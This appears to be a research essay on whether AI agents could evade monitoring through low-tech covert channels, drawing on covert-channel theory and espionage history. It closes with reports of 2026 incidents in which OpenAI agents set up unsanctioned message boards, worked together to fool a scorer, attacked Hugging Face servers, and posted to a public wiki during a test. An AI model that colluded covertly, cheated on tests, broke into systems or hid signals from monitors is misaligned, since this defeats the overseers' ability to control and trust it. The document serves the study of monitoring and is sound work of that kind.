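# Could AI Agents Evade Monitoring through Low-Tech Covert Channels?

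## Covert channels, monitors and what the record of espionage can show

A covert channel is a way of passing information that a system's overseer did not intend and does not expect. People under surveillance have made such channels out of ordinary things, such as the wording of a telegram, a strip of tape on a post, or a digit in a bid. AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks largely on their own, now work under surveillance too. It is an open question in AI safety whether they could use equally simple means to coordinate with one another or hide their intentions while under automated monitoring.

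An engineer can read everything that one agent did in an afternoon, but no staff can read the output of tens of thousands of agents as it appears, so developers give most of the reading to other models. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, OpenAI launched that many agents for one set of experiments in July 2026 and intended to keep them fully isolated from one another. The evaluation group METR (2026) found that about 1,200 of them nevertheless traded messages on an unsanctioned message board. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, describes it as now common for a language model to review an agent's actions, its visible reasoning (the text a model writes while working towards an answer), or both. In the arrangement that GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*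 covers, the monitor reads transcripts and human reviewers examine what it flags, so a signal that it does not flag will probably never reach a person.

Even that arrangement is patchy. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that no mature infrastructure yet exists for monitoring agents at the scale companies deploy them. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

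### Hidden messages and the people who look for them

*Covert channel*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines the term as an unintended or unauthorised channel through which two cooperating parties pass information against the system's security policy, without either of them exceeding its access rights. The last condition matters most here because it means a permissions check will find nothing wrong.

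Steganography hides the existence of a message, while encryption hides only its content. Anderson points out in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* that hiding the content is often not enough. If a soldier exchanges enciphered messages with a hostile government, the traffic alone exposes him, even if no one can read it. Steganography therefore needs a carrier, an innocent-looking message, object or action that holds the signal. For example, the Greeks were warned of Xerxes' plans by a message hidden under the wax of a writing tablet.

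Spies also have to hide that they know each other, so they use dead drops. Pluta's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants*, from the FBI's 2001 case against its own officer Robert Hanssen, defines a dead drop as a prearranged hidden location for exchanging packages, messages and payments, so that officer and agent need not be there at the same time. They also use a signal site, a fixed and usually public spot where one of them leaves a mark, for example in chalk or tape, to tell the other that the drop is loaded.

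A monitor is any person or program that inspects messages, actions or records for signs of wrongdoing. A passive monitor only observes and raises an alarm when something looks wrong, while an active monitor also alters, delays or blocks what passes through. American postal censors in the Second World War were active monitors. Anderson recounts that they deleted lovers' X's, moved the hands of watches in the post, and swapped loose stamps and blank paper for their own. Unlike a passive monitor, an active one can stop a signal without recognising it, but it interferes with everybody's mail.

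### Lampson's bill

The computing literature on covert channels begins with *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973). Suppose a customer runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer's system can stop the program from opening any other files. The confinement problem is the much harder task of stopping the program from passing the data it was allowed to read to the program's owner. Lampson listed ways the data could get out. Some are crude, such as writing it to a file in the owner's directory. In a subtler case, the program varies how heavily it uses the machine, and another program reads the message from the changes in speed.

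His most instructive example is the bill. The service's owner needs a copy to get paid, so nobody can simply block it. Say the job normally costs about $100 and the customer will accept any number of cents. By choosing among the hundred possible endings, the service can send the owner about 6.6 bits in a bill that has the right form and goes to the right person. That is enough to pick out one entry from an agreed list of a hundred facts about the customer.

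Lampson thought suitable restrictions on the form of bills could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Ten bits can still distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Eliminating the leak requires what he called masking, in which the customer determines the amount billed and the owner may refuse the job, much as in a purchase-order system. Where full control is impractical, he proposed capping the channel's capacity, the most information it can carry reliably.

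Lampson called the bill a "legitimate" channel and reserved "covert" for things that were not designed to carry information at all, such as the load on the machine. The term is now used more broadly, and the bill counts as a covert channel because the customer expects it to convey only a price. His view that a trustworthy system has to enumerate and block every possible channel is more troubling for anyone designing a monitor, because there is unlikely to be a rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

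### Simmons's prisoners

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, posed a problem in which two accomplices in widely separated cells want to plan an escape. They can write to each other only through trustees who work for the warden, and the warden reads every letter and passes only those that look harmless. He allows the letters because he hopes to deceive a prisoner by forging or altering one. The prisoners foresee this and insist on being able to authenticate each other's letters.

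Simmons later explained in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that the prisoners can use some of the authentication bits that protect against forgery to carry a hidden message, without changing the open text. If every letter ends in a ten-bit check code and only one code is valid for each text, a warden who forges a letter by guessing the code has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. If the prisoners accept eight codes for each text, their choice among the eight carries three hidden bits, but the warden's chance rises to 1 in 128. He can still read every word, and the code looks the same as before. Simmons found that, under quite reasonable conditions, detecting that such a channel exists can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

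The prison was an analogy for arms control. Anderson explains that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report facts such as the number of missiles, but not their location. Each side had to consider whether the other's equipment could hide the missiles' location in the permitted reports.

### The four parts of a channel

Hanssen and the Russians signalled each other without using mathematics. The Christian Science Monitor's *An espionage tale unfolds* describes white adhesive tape on a signpost near a wooden footbridge in suburban Virginia. One vertical strip from Hanssen meant he was ready to receive a package, and the Russians answered with one horizontal strip. The tape signal has the same four parts as the bill and the letters: a shared convention, a carrier, a route to the receiver, and a receiver who acts on the signal.

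| Part | Lampson's bill | The prisoners' letters | Hanssen's tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared convention | Which amount stands for which fact | Which valid code stands for which hidden message | Vertical for "ready to receive", horizontal for the reply |
| Carrier | The amount charged | The check code | Tape on a signpost |
| Route | The owner's copy of the bill | The warden's trustees | A public place that both sides could pass |
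| Receiver who acts | The owner, who exploits the data | The accomplice, who joins the escape | The Russians, who leave a package |

A channel needs all four parts, so a monitor can attack whichever is weakest.

If the monitor learns the convention, it can read the signals or send false ones. An overseer of AI agents can try the same thing by posing as a collaborator and seeing whether an agent responds. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026), which applies Lampson's problem to AI agents, gives theoretical reasons to doubt that this will keep working. Agents may need no prior agreement, because common knowledge gives them Schelling points, options that each party expects the other to pick. Agents that learn to cooperate may also settle on one of many workable conventions through accidents of training, which an outsider generally cannot predict. And agents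 that authenticate their messages, as the prisoners did, will not be fooled by an impostor.

The wartime censors altered the carrier, the visible message that might hide a signal. One of them changed a telegram reading "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The reply suggested that the exact word had been a signal, which the rewording had spoiled. Rewording does not always work so well. An active monitor can block a channel completely if the hidden part separates cleanly from the rest of the message. Where the two cannot be cleanly separated, Anderson argues, the monitor can often only slow the channel down.

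Routes have physical or technical locations, and a monitor can find them. The encyclopedia entry *Dead-Letter Box* notes that a dead drop makes surveillance harder because the two parties never make contact. Yet days before Hanssen's arrest, FBI agents found a parcel that Russian agents had left under an outdoor amphitheatre in Arlington, retrieved it and photographed the $50,000 inside. The equivalent in computing is to close routes altogether. Lampson considered total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program, but dismissed it as quite impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. Total isolation would hardly be practical for agents that have to work as a team either.

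The remaining place to look is the receiver's behaviour, where a hidden message's value must eventually show. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) measures this value by comparing the receiver with a "sentinel", a trusted agent of similar ability that does not know the code. Both attempt a task with and without the suspect message, and the difference between their gains is the steganographic gap. If the message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 80% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the gap is 20 percentage points, or two thirds of the receiver's gain. The method can work even when the text is statistically indistinguishable from innocent text. However, the overseer must choose a task on which the hidden content would help, and Schroeder de Witt adds that the effects must become visible before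 the harm is done.

### What makes a channel low-tech

A low-tech covert channel is made from ordinary permitted actions, without special equipment or advanced cryptography. Hanssen's tape and the bill fit this definition, but Simmons's check codes do not.

Much security work involves looking for things that should not be there, such as ciphertext, an unfamiliar program or a breach of access rights. A low-tech channel leaves none of these behind. In *City of Spies* (Hruby, 2023), a retired senior CIA officer describes seeing a sticker on a park bench in Washington and wondering whether a spy or a child had put it there. Even someone who knew the trade could not tell from the sticker itself. Context could settle the question, such as who put the sticker there, who came past and what they did next. When the FBI searched Hanssen's car, it found items typically used to mark signal sites, according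 to Pluta. Tape or chalk in a car is usually innocent, but the searchers already suspected Hanssen, and the same car held classified documents.

Simple signals carry little information. A strip of tape could convey little more than yes, while Hanssen needed packages and computer diskettes to hand over more than 6,000 pages of documents. But the tape was enough to start an exchange because the two sides had arranged everything else beforehand, so a monitor cannot safely ignore a signal just because it is small.

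### What the espionage record leaves out

Espionage offers plenty of evidence about channels of this kind, but the sample is badly skewed toward spies who were caught. Pluta could cite 27 letters from Hanssen, 33 packages that the Russians left for him and 22 that he left for them, over a period starting in 1985. These details are public because the FBI caught him. Even this record may miss some of his early activity. *Dead-Letter Box* puts his use of dead drops at 22 years, which would move the start back to about 1979. If that is right, the investigators who wrote the complaint missed about six years of activity, even though they were by then studying him very closely.

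Because of the missing cases, we cannot estimate how often such methods succeed. Twenty exposed users of dead drops might be twenty out of 25 or twenty out of 2,000. The missing cases can also bias the record in either direction. The absence of uncaught spies makes simple channels look weaker than they were. But the record probably also omits clumsy amateurs whom a service stopped in the first week and dealt with quietly, which makes the channels look stronger.

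Secrecy also removes details from the public record. Pluta wrote that Hanssen compromised "an entire technical program of enormous value" to the US government, but the affidavit does not name the program. Its summary of the charges also does not identify the FBI surveillance methods that Hanssen described to the KGB. Readers can therefore learn that the dead drops survived for years, but not exactly what surveillance they escaped.

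Famous cases are also unusual. Hanssen worked in FBI counterintelligence. He told the KGB which ways of operating were secure from FBI surveillance, and he searched the bureau's records for his own name, home address and signal site. His long run as a spy is therefore evidence about the value of inside knowledge at least as much as about low-tech signals such as adhesive tape.

Leaks from computer systems can also go unnoticed. Lampson observed that a customer will generally see no sign that a service program has leaked data, whereas a miscalculation leaves a wrong answer as evidence. A clean incident log is therefore weak evidence that nothing got through. History can establish that a particular simple method worked against a particular watcher for a time, and often how it ended. A better way to measure how often monitors miss such channels is a trial in which the experimenters plant the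 signals themselves and so know how many there were to find.

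## How people under heavy surveillance communicated by simple means

### Tolkachev in Moscow

Few simple channels are documented from beginning to end. One exception is the channel used by Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow institute that designed military radar. He spied for the CIA from 1978 until the KGB arrested him in 1985. Royden (2003) describes the case in *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky*, largely from the CIA's operational files.

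The KGB tailed CIA officers around Moscow, often heavily, but even its large staff could not follow every foreigner all the time. So the officers kept to a dull, regular routine of shopping, walking the dog and taking their children out, hoping that the surveillance teams would get bored and move on to someone else.

Making first contact was the slowest part. Tolkachev approached Americans seven times over about 14 months, beginning at a petrol station that diplomats used, before a CIA officer spoke to him by telephone. The KGB often sent false volunteers, so CIA headquarters had good reason to ignore him. Tolkachev understood that the CIA was afraid to contact a man who would not give his name, but he was afraid to put it on paper. On his sixth attempt he handed over all but two digits of his telephone number. He then stood in line at a bus stop holding two pieces of plywood, each with one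 of the missing digits, while the wife of the local CIA chief drove past and wrote them down.

Once the CIA trusted Tolkachev, the two sides could rely on agreed signals. If a caller seemed to have the wrong number and asked for Olga, Anna or Nina, the name directed him to one of three dead drops. If the caller asked for Valeriy, it meant a meeting in an hour. At other times Tolkachev opened a particular window in his flat at lunchtime to signal that he could come. In 1978 he also posted three innocent-looking letters with invisible writing on the back. All three arrived with signs that someone had opened them, presumably the Soviet authorities, but whoever opened them had missed the writing.

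Tolkachev disliked dead drops because a stranger might find one, and the documents inside would lead the KGB to him. From April 1979 he and his case officers relied almost entirely on meetings in the street or, later, in his parked car. They held more than 20 over the next five years. The CIA also gave him more advanced equipment, but it had little success. He returned a short-range transmitter because he could not get it to work, and after repairs they used it for one exchange in March 1982. A shortwave receiver never led to a meeting, partly because he had no privacy at home in the evenings.

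His greatest worry was his library card, which listed the many sensitive documents he had signed out that had nothing to do with his work. If the KGB suspected a leak, it would check the card first. The CIA forged a clean card, and he replaced the real one with it in 1981.

The KGB seized Tolkachev's case officer at a meeting site on 13 June 1985. The usual signal had appeared in the window that day. If the KGB was already holding Tolkachev, as seems likely, it had learned the convention and was using it as bait. Royden has little doubt that Edward Lee Howard, a dismissed CIA officer, had betrayed Tolkachev. As late as January, the case officer had seen no change in KGB surveillance.

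### Two fugitives and their couriers

Bernardo Provenzano, the head of the Sicilian Mafia, hid from the police from 1963 until they caught him in April 2006. According to Polizia di Stato, the Italian state police, his former deputy told magistrates that Provenzano avoided telephones because any signal might reveal his hiding place. Provenzano sent orders on small typed notes called *pizzini*, which trusted men carried by hand. The Los Angeles Times' *Luck Finally Runs Out for Italy's Boss of Bosses* reports that some of the notes travelled in packages of clean laundry.

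Police found the Mafia boss Bernardo Provenzano by following deliveries to him. Polizia di Stato's *Arrestato il boss della mafia Bernardo Provenzano* describes investigators tracking notes and parcels along a relay of couriers, and La Repubblica's *Provenzano in carcere a Terni nei pizzini nomi di insospettabili* (2006) reports that they filmed his "postmen" for weeks. On the morning of the arrest, they watched a parcel of clothes from his wife reach a farmhouse outside Corleone, and they went in after an arm reached out of the door to take it.

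They did this without being able to read everything he wrote. South China Morning Post's *Cracking the mafia's secret code* reports that prosecutors took another year to decipher the code in his notes, and that this led to further arrests. Paper messages also tend to accumulate. Gazzetta del Sud's *In una rubrica i contatti di Provenzano* (2003) reports that, three years before the arrest, officers found 31 undelivered letters in a country house, along with the names and telephone numbers of his suspected helpers.

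Palermo's police chief insisted that nobody had betrayed Provenzano. Poliziamoderna's *Scacco al boss* also rejects the idea that the Mafia gave him up, although a police magazine could be expected to favor that version. The notes were only part of the reason he stayed free for 43 years. Corrupt officials and the Mafia's code of silence also protected him, and *When a Godfather Becomes Expendable* repeats a story that he once escaped because the forces chasing him were feuding with each other.

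Osama bin Laden faced much more powerful surveillance, including satellites, aircraft and the interception of telephone calls. The Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy reconstructed his precautions from letters that American forces captured when they killed him in May 2011. He saved his messages on memory cards or similar devices and gave them to a courier. The courier met the recipient's courier in a tunnel or the covered part of a market, preferably on a cloudy day. Bin Laden told his commanders to use no more than one or two couriers each.

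In the official account, American intelligence found the courier without intercepting anything he carried. Detainees gave his nickname soon after the attacks of September 2001, but CIA's *Minutes and Years* says it took years to match it to a real name. Arab News reported in May 2011 that the courier had then made the simple mistake of talking by telephone in 2010 with someone the Americans were already monitoring. According to 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *The President Considers*, the call placed him in Peshawar, and his white jeep, which had a rhinoceros on its spare tyre, led to a walled compound in Abbottabad.

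Avoiding every trace works poorly when everyone nearby leaves some, because the absence stands out. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials*, one official said that the care taken by the courier and his brother had "reinforced our belief that we were on the right track". Their house was worth about $1 million but had no telephone or internet connection, and its residents burned their rubbish while the neighbours put theirs out for collection.

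The journalist Seymour Hersh disputed the official account, claiming that an informant, rather than the courier, had revealed where bin Laden was. The White House denied this (The Intercept, 2015). Even in the official account, detainees had told the CIA whom to look for before machine surveillance exposed the channel.

### The tap code in Hanoi

North Vietnam held many captured American airmen in Hoa Lo prison in Hanoi, often in solitary confinement. According to PBS's *The Tap Code*, guards searched the cells without warning and often caught and severely punished prisoners who whispered or passed notes. In June 1965, four prisoners who shared a cell and expected to be split up again agreed on a code they could tap through a wall.

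One of the four, Captain Carlyle Harris, told The JAG Reporter (2020) that he had learned it from an instructor on a survival course. The instructor told the class that American prisoners in the Second World War had tapped messages along a water pipe. Harris wondered how anyone could tap the dashes in Morse code, and after class the instructor drew the answer on a blackboard.

The tap code, as Humanities Moments describes it, represents each letter by two groups of taps. The code arranges 25 letters in a five-by-five grid, with C standing in for K. The first group gives the row and the second gives the column, so A is one tap and then one more, while Z is five and then five more. "Escape" takes 33 taps. If all letters were equally common, the average would be six taps per letter, which is slow but bearable for people with plenty of time.

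*U.S. Air Force Vietnam POW Taught Fellow Prisoners to Communicate* (Hymel, 2025) recounts how Harris and his cellmates taught the code to others, and how it spread to prisoners who came later. The prisoners also sent coded messages in other ways. *Intelligence Support to Communications with US POWs in Vietnam* (Peterson and Taylor, 2016) describes Commander Jeremiah Denton sweeping the prison yard in a rhythm that carried messages to the whole cell block while the guards looked on. Another prisoner spent four or five days teaching a cipher to Commander James Stockdale, a senior officer, by wiggling his big toe at the edge of a cell door.

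North Vietnam released the prisoners in 1973, after Harris had spent 2,871 days in captivity. Humanities Moments leaves open whether the guards didn't notice the tapping or noticed it but didn't understand it. A guard who heard tapping could have moved the prisoners apart without decoding it.

### Motorcycles in a war game

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a $250 million American military exercise, with more than 13,500 service members and a mix of real and simulated forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger to get around American electronic surveillance, according to U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002). His forces attacked first, and the American side lost an entire carrier group in the simulation.

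This case is much weaker evidence than the others because the riders existed only in the simulation. Sceptics have complained that the riders delivered orders instantly. If so, Van Riper had the secrecy of couriers without the delay, and the result is of little use for judging how real messengers would have fared.

Van Riper himself complained that the organisers had made the game too easy for the Americans. National Security Archive (2024) reports that he called it "rigged". According to The Spokesman-Review, he concluded that the organisers had ensured an American victory by restricting his tactics. His report on the exercise, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), also notes that the plan defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept under test. Almost any result short of rejection would have qualified. U.S. Joint Forces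 Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* nevertheless described the exercise as the most realistic assessment of its concepts so far. It may be both that the riders were too fast and that the later rules were too restrictive.

Van Riper's style of command is more useful here than his use of motorcycles. According to *The US Military Rigged a War Game*, he wanted his forces to act without direct control, relying on their "implicit understanding" of his intent. Subordinates who already know what their commander wants need fewer orders, so an eavesdropper has less to intercept.

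### What simple channels have in common, and what they cost

The real channels depended on arrangements made in advance. The four airmen shared a cell when they agreed on their code. Tolkachev's instructions reached him in a construction worker's dirty mitten. The signal could then be small and public, as Hanssen's tape was. On two days in May 1972, a pair of American reconnaissance planes set off sonic booms over Hanoi, exactly 15 seconds apart. Much of the city must have heard them, but to the prisoners in Hoa Lo who had proposed an escape plan, the booms meant that Washington had approved it.

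People hid signals in things that guards and police saw every day, such as laundry, sweeping or an open window. To treat these as suspicious, the watchers would have had to inspect a great deal of ordinary activity.

People under surveillance also made contact rarely. The CIA did not meet Tolkachev between March and November 1981, to give the KGB fewer chances to discover him. If each meeting carried an independent 2% risk of exposure, the total risk would be about 33% over 20 meetings and 18% over ten. Meeting less often was therefore one of the easiest ways to reduce the risk, though it slowed communication.

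| Channel | Delay | What it could carry | Who it could reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolkachev's meetings | Two or three months apart in the first 18 months | Nearly 200 rolls of film at the largest handover | A few case officers | Royden |
| Provenzano's notes | Sometimes weeks, even over a short distance | A small typed note | Mafia members, through a relay | *When a Godfather Becomes Expendable* |
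| Bin Laden's couriers | Probably at least a week for a reply | Files on a memory card | Other leaders' couriers | Combating Terrorism Center |
| Tap code | Almost none | About six taps a letter | Prisoners within earshot | Humanities Moments |
| Prisoners' secret letters | From just over a week to years | A page of hidden writing, or a few coded facts | Families and US intelligence | Peterson and Taylor |

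No channel in the table combines high speed, high capacity and long range. A memory card holds a lot of data, but someone has to carry it slowly across Pakistan. The tap code was immediate but worked only within earshot.

Bin Laden knowingly accepted the delays and told a subordinate to limit visits "even if this slows down the work". The Combating Terrorism Center points out that al-Qaeda could not mount a significant attack on the United States while he was in hiding. The courier system was surely not the only reason, as the organisation was also losing many of its leaders. But it is hard to run a complicated operation when it takes a week to ask a question and get an answer.

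Secrecy also wore people out. By January 2011 the two brothers who had hidden bin Laden for eight years were arguing with him openly. Bin Laden described them as "exhausted" and agreed to move out by September.

The watchers in the four real cases never broke a channel by finding and reading a hidden message. The Italian police followed the parcels, an insider probably identified Tolkachev, and detainees pointed to bin Laden's courier. The prisoners used the tap code until they went home. Because these cases are famous, they probably understate how often censors find hidden messages. Still, a monitor that only read messages would have been looking in the wrong place in at least three of them.

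### Agreement without a meeting

Stockdale's first letters from prison are a partial exception to the rule about advance agreement. He and his wife, Sybil, had no worked-out code. He wrote about friends in ways that made no sense and used nicknames out of context, so she realised that something was wrong and took the letters to naval intelligence. The odd passages suggested the names of other prisoners. A mention of *Darkness at Noon*, Arthur Koestler's novel about a Stalinist prison, hinted at how the guards were treating the prisoners. Sybil recognised the odd passages because she knew the couple's friends, but a censor without that knowledge could have missed them.

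The economist Thomas Schelling had described the general principle in *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960. Suppose you have to meet someone in New York City, but neither of you knows where or when, and you cannot communicate. Hundreds of places would do equally well. Schelling put this problem to a group of people in New Haven, Connecticut. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

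Grand Central stands out as a meeting place, even though it is not an especially good one, and each person can expect the other to notice this. Schelling called such options focal points. Schroeder de Witt, who calls them Schelling points, thinks they could let AI agents coordinate without any prior agreement. Each person goes where they think the other will expect them to go, knowing that the other is reasoning the same way. The choice also depends on who is making it. Trains from New Haven arrived at Grand Central, and people from another city might have chosen somewhere else.

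Schelling also asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they matched their partner. Of the 42 who answered, 36 said heads. Two respondents picked at random would match about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two people who tossed coins. A slight shared sense that heads comes first produced this difference without anyone sending a message.

One weakness of focal points as a secret channel is that outsiders can guess them too. A detective who knew that two people from New Haven had to find each other in New York would also go to Grand Central. Tolkachev faced a similar problem. A petrol station that diplomats used was a sensible place to look for an American, so the KGB could easily have sent a false volunteer there.

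The second weakness is that a focal point helps people choose the same action but gives neither of them new information. Two spies might both turn up at noon, but neither would learn from this which radar the other had photographed. For that they need a shared list matching signals to facts, and the more facts there are, the less likely two people are to guess the same list. Stockdale managed to convey a few names. For fuller reports he used invisible writing, and later a cipher that another prisoner had to teach him.

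### How AI agents compare

AI agents seem to have an advantage in settling on a shared convention, because two copies of one model have the same training and so have far more in common than two residents of New Haven. If a model gives its favourite answer to some question 90% of the time, two copies working separately will give the same answer at least 81% of the time, if they interpret the question the same way. They may not, because agents usually have different instructions and tasks, and either can change which answer seems obvious.

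Experiments with ordinary coordination games have had mixed results. In the 2025 paper *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, Elif Akata and colleagues had models play a game in which both players gain by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. The natural solution is to take turns. OpenAI's GPT-4 tended to keep choosing its own preferred option, even when its partner alternated. It coordinated better when the researchers first asked it to predict its partner's choice.

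Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli found more success in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, also from 2025. They repeatedly paired agents from a group and had both choose a name from a short list. The two agents scored if their choices matched, and then saw each other's choice. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on a single name.

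Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, so GPT-4's failures are weak evidence that current agents would fail. The second study's success is more informative, since newer models can presumably do at least as well. But the agents in that study practiced over many rounds and saw the result each time, while agents working on separate tasks may get no practice.

Shared training also helps the overseer, who can run the same model. The guards at Hoa Lo could not question a copy of Stockdale, but a developer can ask a copy of a model thousands of times which option it would pick and see which answers recur. This would not catch everything. Ashery and colleagues found that a group could develop a strong preference that its members did not show individually, so questioning one copy may not reveal what a thousand copies would settle on together.

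Memory is mostly a weakness for AI agents. Tolkachev could memorize a year's timetable, and the KGB could not search his head for it. An AI agent usually starts each task with no memory of the last one, unless its developer has given it somewhere to keep notes, which the developer can read. A convention that two agents worked out during one task would therefore normally be lost by the next unless someone wrote it down. A convention learned in training could outlast any one agent, because every new copy of the model starts with what it learned in training.

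The agents have far more places to hide messages than the prisoners did. An airman in Hoa Lo had a wall, a broom and an occasional letter, while a software agent may produce thousands of lines of code and comments in a day as part of its normal work. However, the agent's output generally stays in a log. Tapping left no record, but prosecutors could still decipher Provenzano's notes a year after his arrest. A developer who keeps good logs can also decipher messages long after they were sent, and can search old logs with newer monitors.

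AI agents in a well-run system are at a clear disadvantage in finding routes for secret messages. Tolkachev's case officers could disappear into a city that the KGB did not fully control, but an AI agent can reach only the files, tools and networks that its environment exposes. The operator can in principle record every use of them, while no secret police force could track every pedestrian.

The words "in principle" matter because a developer may misunderstand its own system. The unsanctioned message board that METR described was a route nobody had meant to provide. The delays that hampered human couriers may also matter little to agents, because a message that would have taken bin Laden's courier a week can arrive in well under a second if a route is open.

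Finally, someone has to receive the message and act on it. Agents do not get tired or have personal quarrels. There can also be far more of them, though human conspirators usually saw large numbers as a danger. If each participant independently had a 1% chance of reporting the scheme, a group of three would keep its secret about 97% of the time, while a group of 1,200 would almost certainly fail to. But copies of one model are not independent. If one copy is disposed to report, many of the others probably are too, and adding a thousand copies of a model disposed to keep quiet may not make a leak much more likely.

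## The unsanctioned message boards AI agents used in 2026

The first message board began on 12 May 2026, when an OpenAI agent in a training run could not reach a protein database file it needed. It reasoned that an agent working elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note on a shared service that did not isolate its users from one another: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began leaving similar notes. OpenAI, which described these events in a technical report in August, says the notes gradually became a message board.

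OpenAI's training had probably encouraged its agents to communicate this way, though the company had not intended it. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official collaboration tool, and believes the agents generalised from that tool to improvised channels. In one training run for the model that later caused most of the damage, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the rate of serious cases, such as passing other agents data they should not have had, rose sharply.

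On 6 July OpenAI replaced the shared service with a fresh copy, which erased the messages but not what the model had learned. Agents in the next round of tests ran on a model that had trained while the old board was in use, and they set up a new board within two days despite having no memory between tasks.

### The July board

In the tests, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, the flag. Some of the tasks, 30% to 40% by the designers' estimate, are impossible because the flaw does not lead to the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

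Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed other agents using the same service and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

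The messages were terse and full of jargon, yet other agents often understood them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks. This fits Schroeder de Witt's argument about common knowledge, although the agents wrote in abbreviated English and so did not have to guess a code.

Agents developed new conventions as the board grew. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart, and nobody wrote to the first one. Agents announced holds and vetoes to avoid interfering with each other's work. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some started signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents posted keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. These signatures would have made it harder for an overseer to pose as a fellow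 agent, though at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

At first the agents mostly sought help with their tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, although OpenAI ran no such check.

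One agent organised much of this work. It had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, and the founder gave it a file of notes about ten hours after the board began. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that originated with this organiser. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others learn about the scorer, sometimes under pressure from other agents. The investigators noticed no free-riding.

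As part of the same search, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for information about how the scorer worked. They broke in on 11 July, and about 700 took part over the following days. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% soon joined it. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

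Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on. One noted in its reasoning that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part. It had worked out that another agent was probably uploading malicious datasets, and decided to avoid what it called "malicious activity". In a separate case, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset but dropped the plan after another agent vetoed it. No agent warned a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered doing so.

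### Eighteen thousand posts on a German wiki

On 4 September, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen announced that they had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a public German-language wiki. According to their report, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, people had edited the wiki about 20 times in the previous decade. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that they used 3,700 different names.

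The agents appear to have been taking a timed test of web research, in which they could read the internet but were not supposed to write to it. A typical task had five questions. In one task, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and then a long break, but only 65 seconds for a follow-up question it had not seen before. Answers from other agents would have helped. The posts began on 24 May with lists of useful links. Activity jumped on 16 June, when the agents started writing directly to one another and cheating together.

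The evidence tying the agents to OpenAI was circumstantial at first. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that roughly half the account names referred to OpenAI. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* adds that about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI often uses. Neither fact proves much, since anyone can choose such a name and many other companies use Microsoft's cloud. The timing was more suggestive. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped abruptly on 22 June and returned only briefly in July.

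On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had appropriated wiki sites as impromptu message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The company considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed. It said that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents and promised to publish a reporting framework. It did not say when it had learned of the posts.

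Nolan writes that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not fully address the claim about executives. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when.

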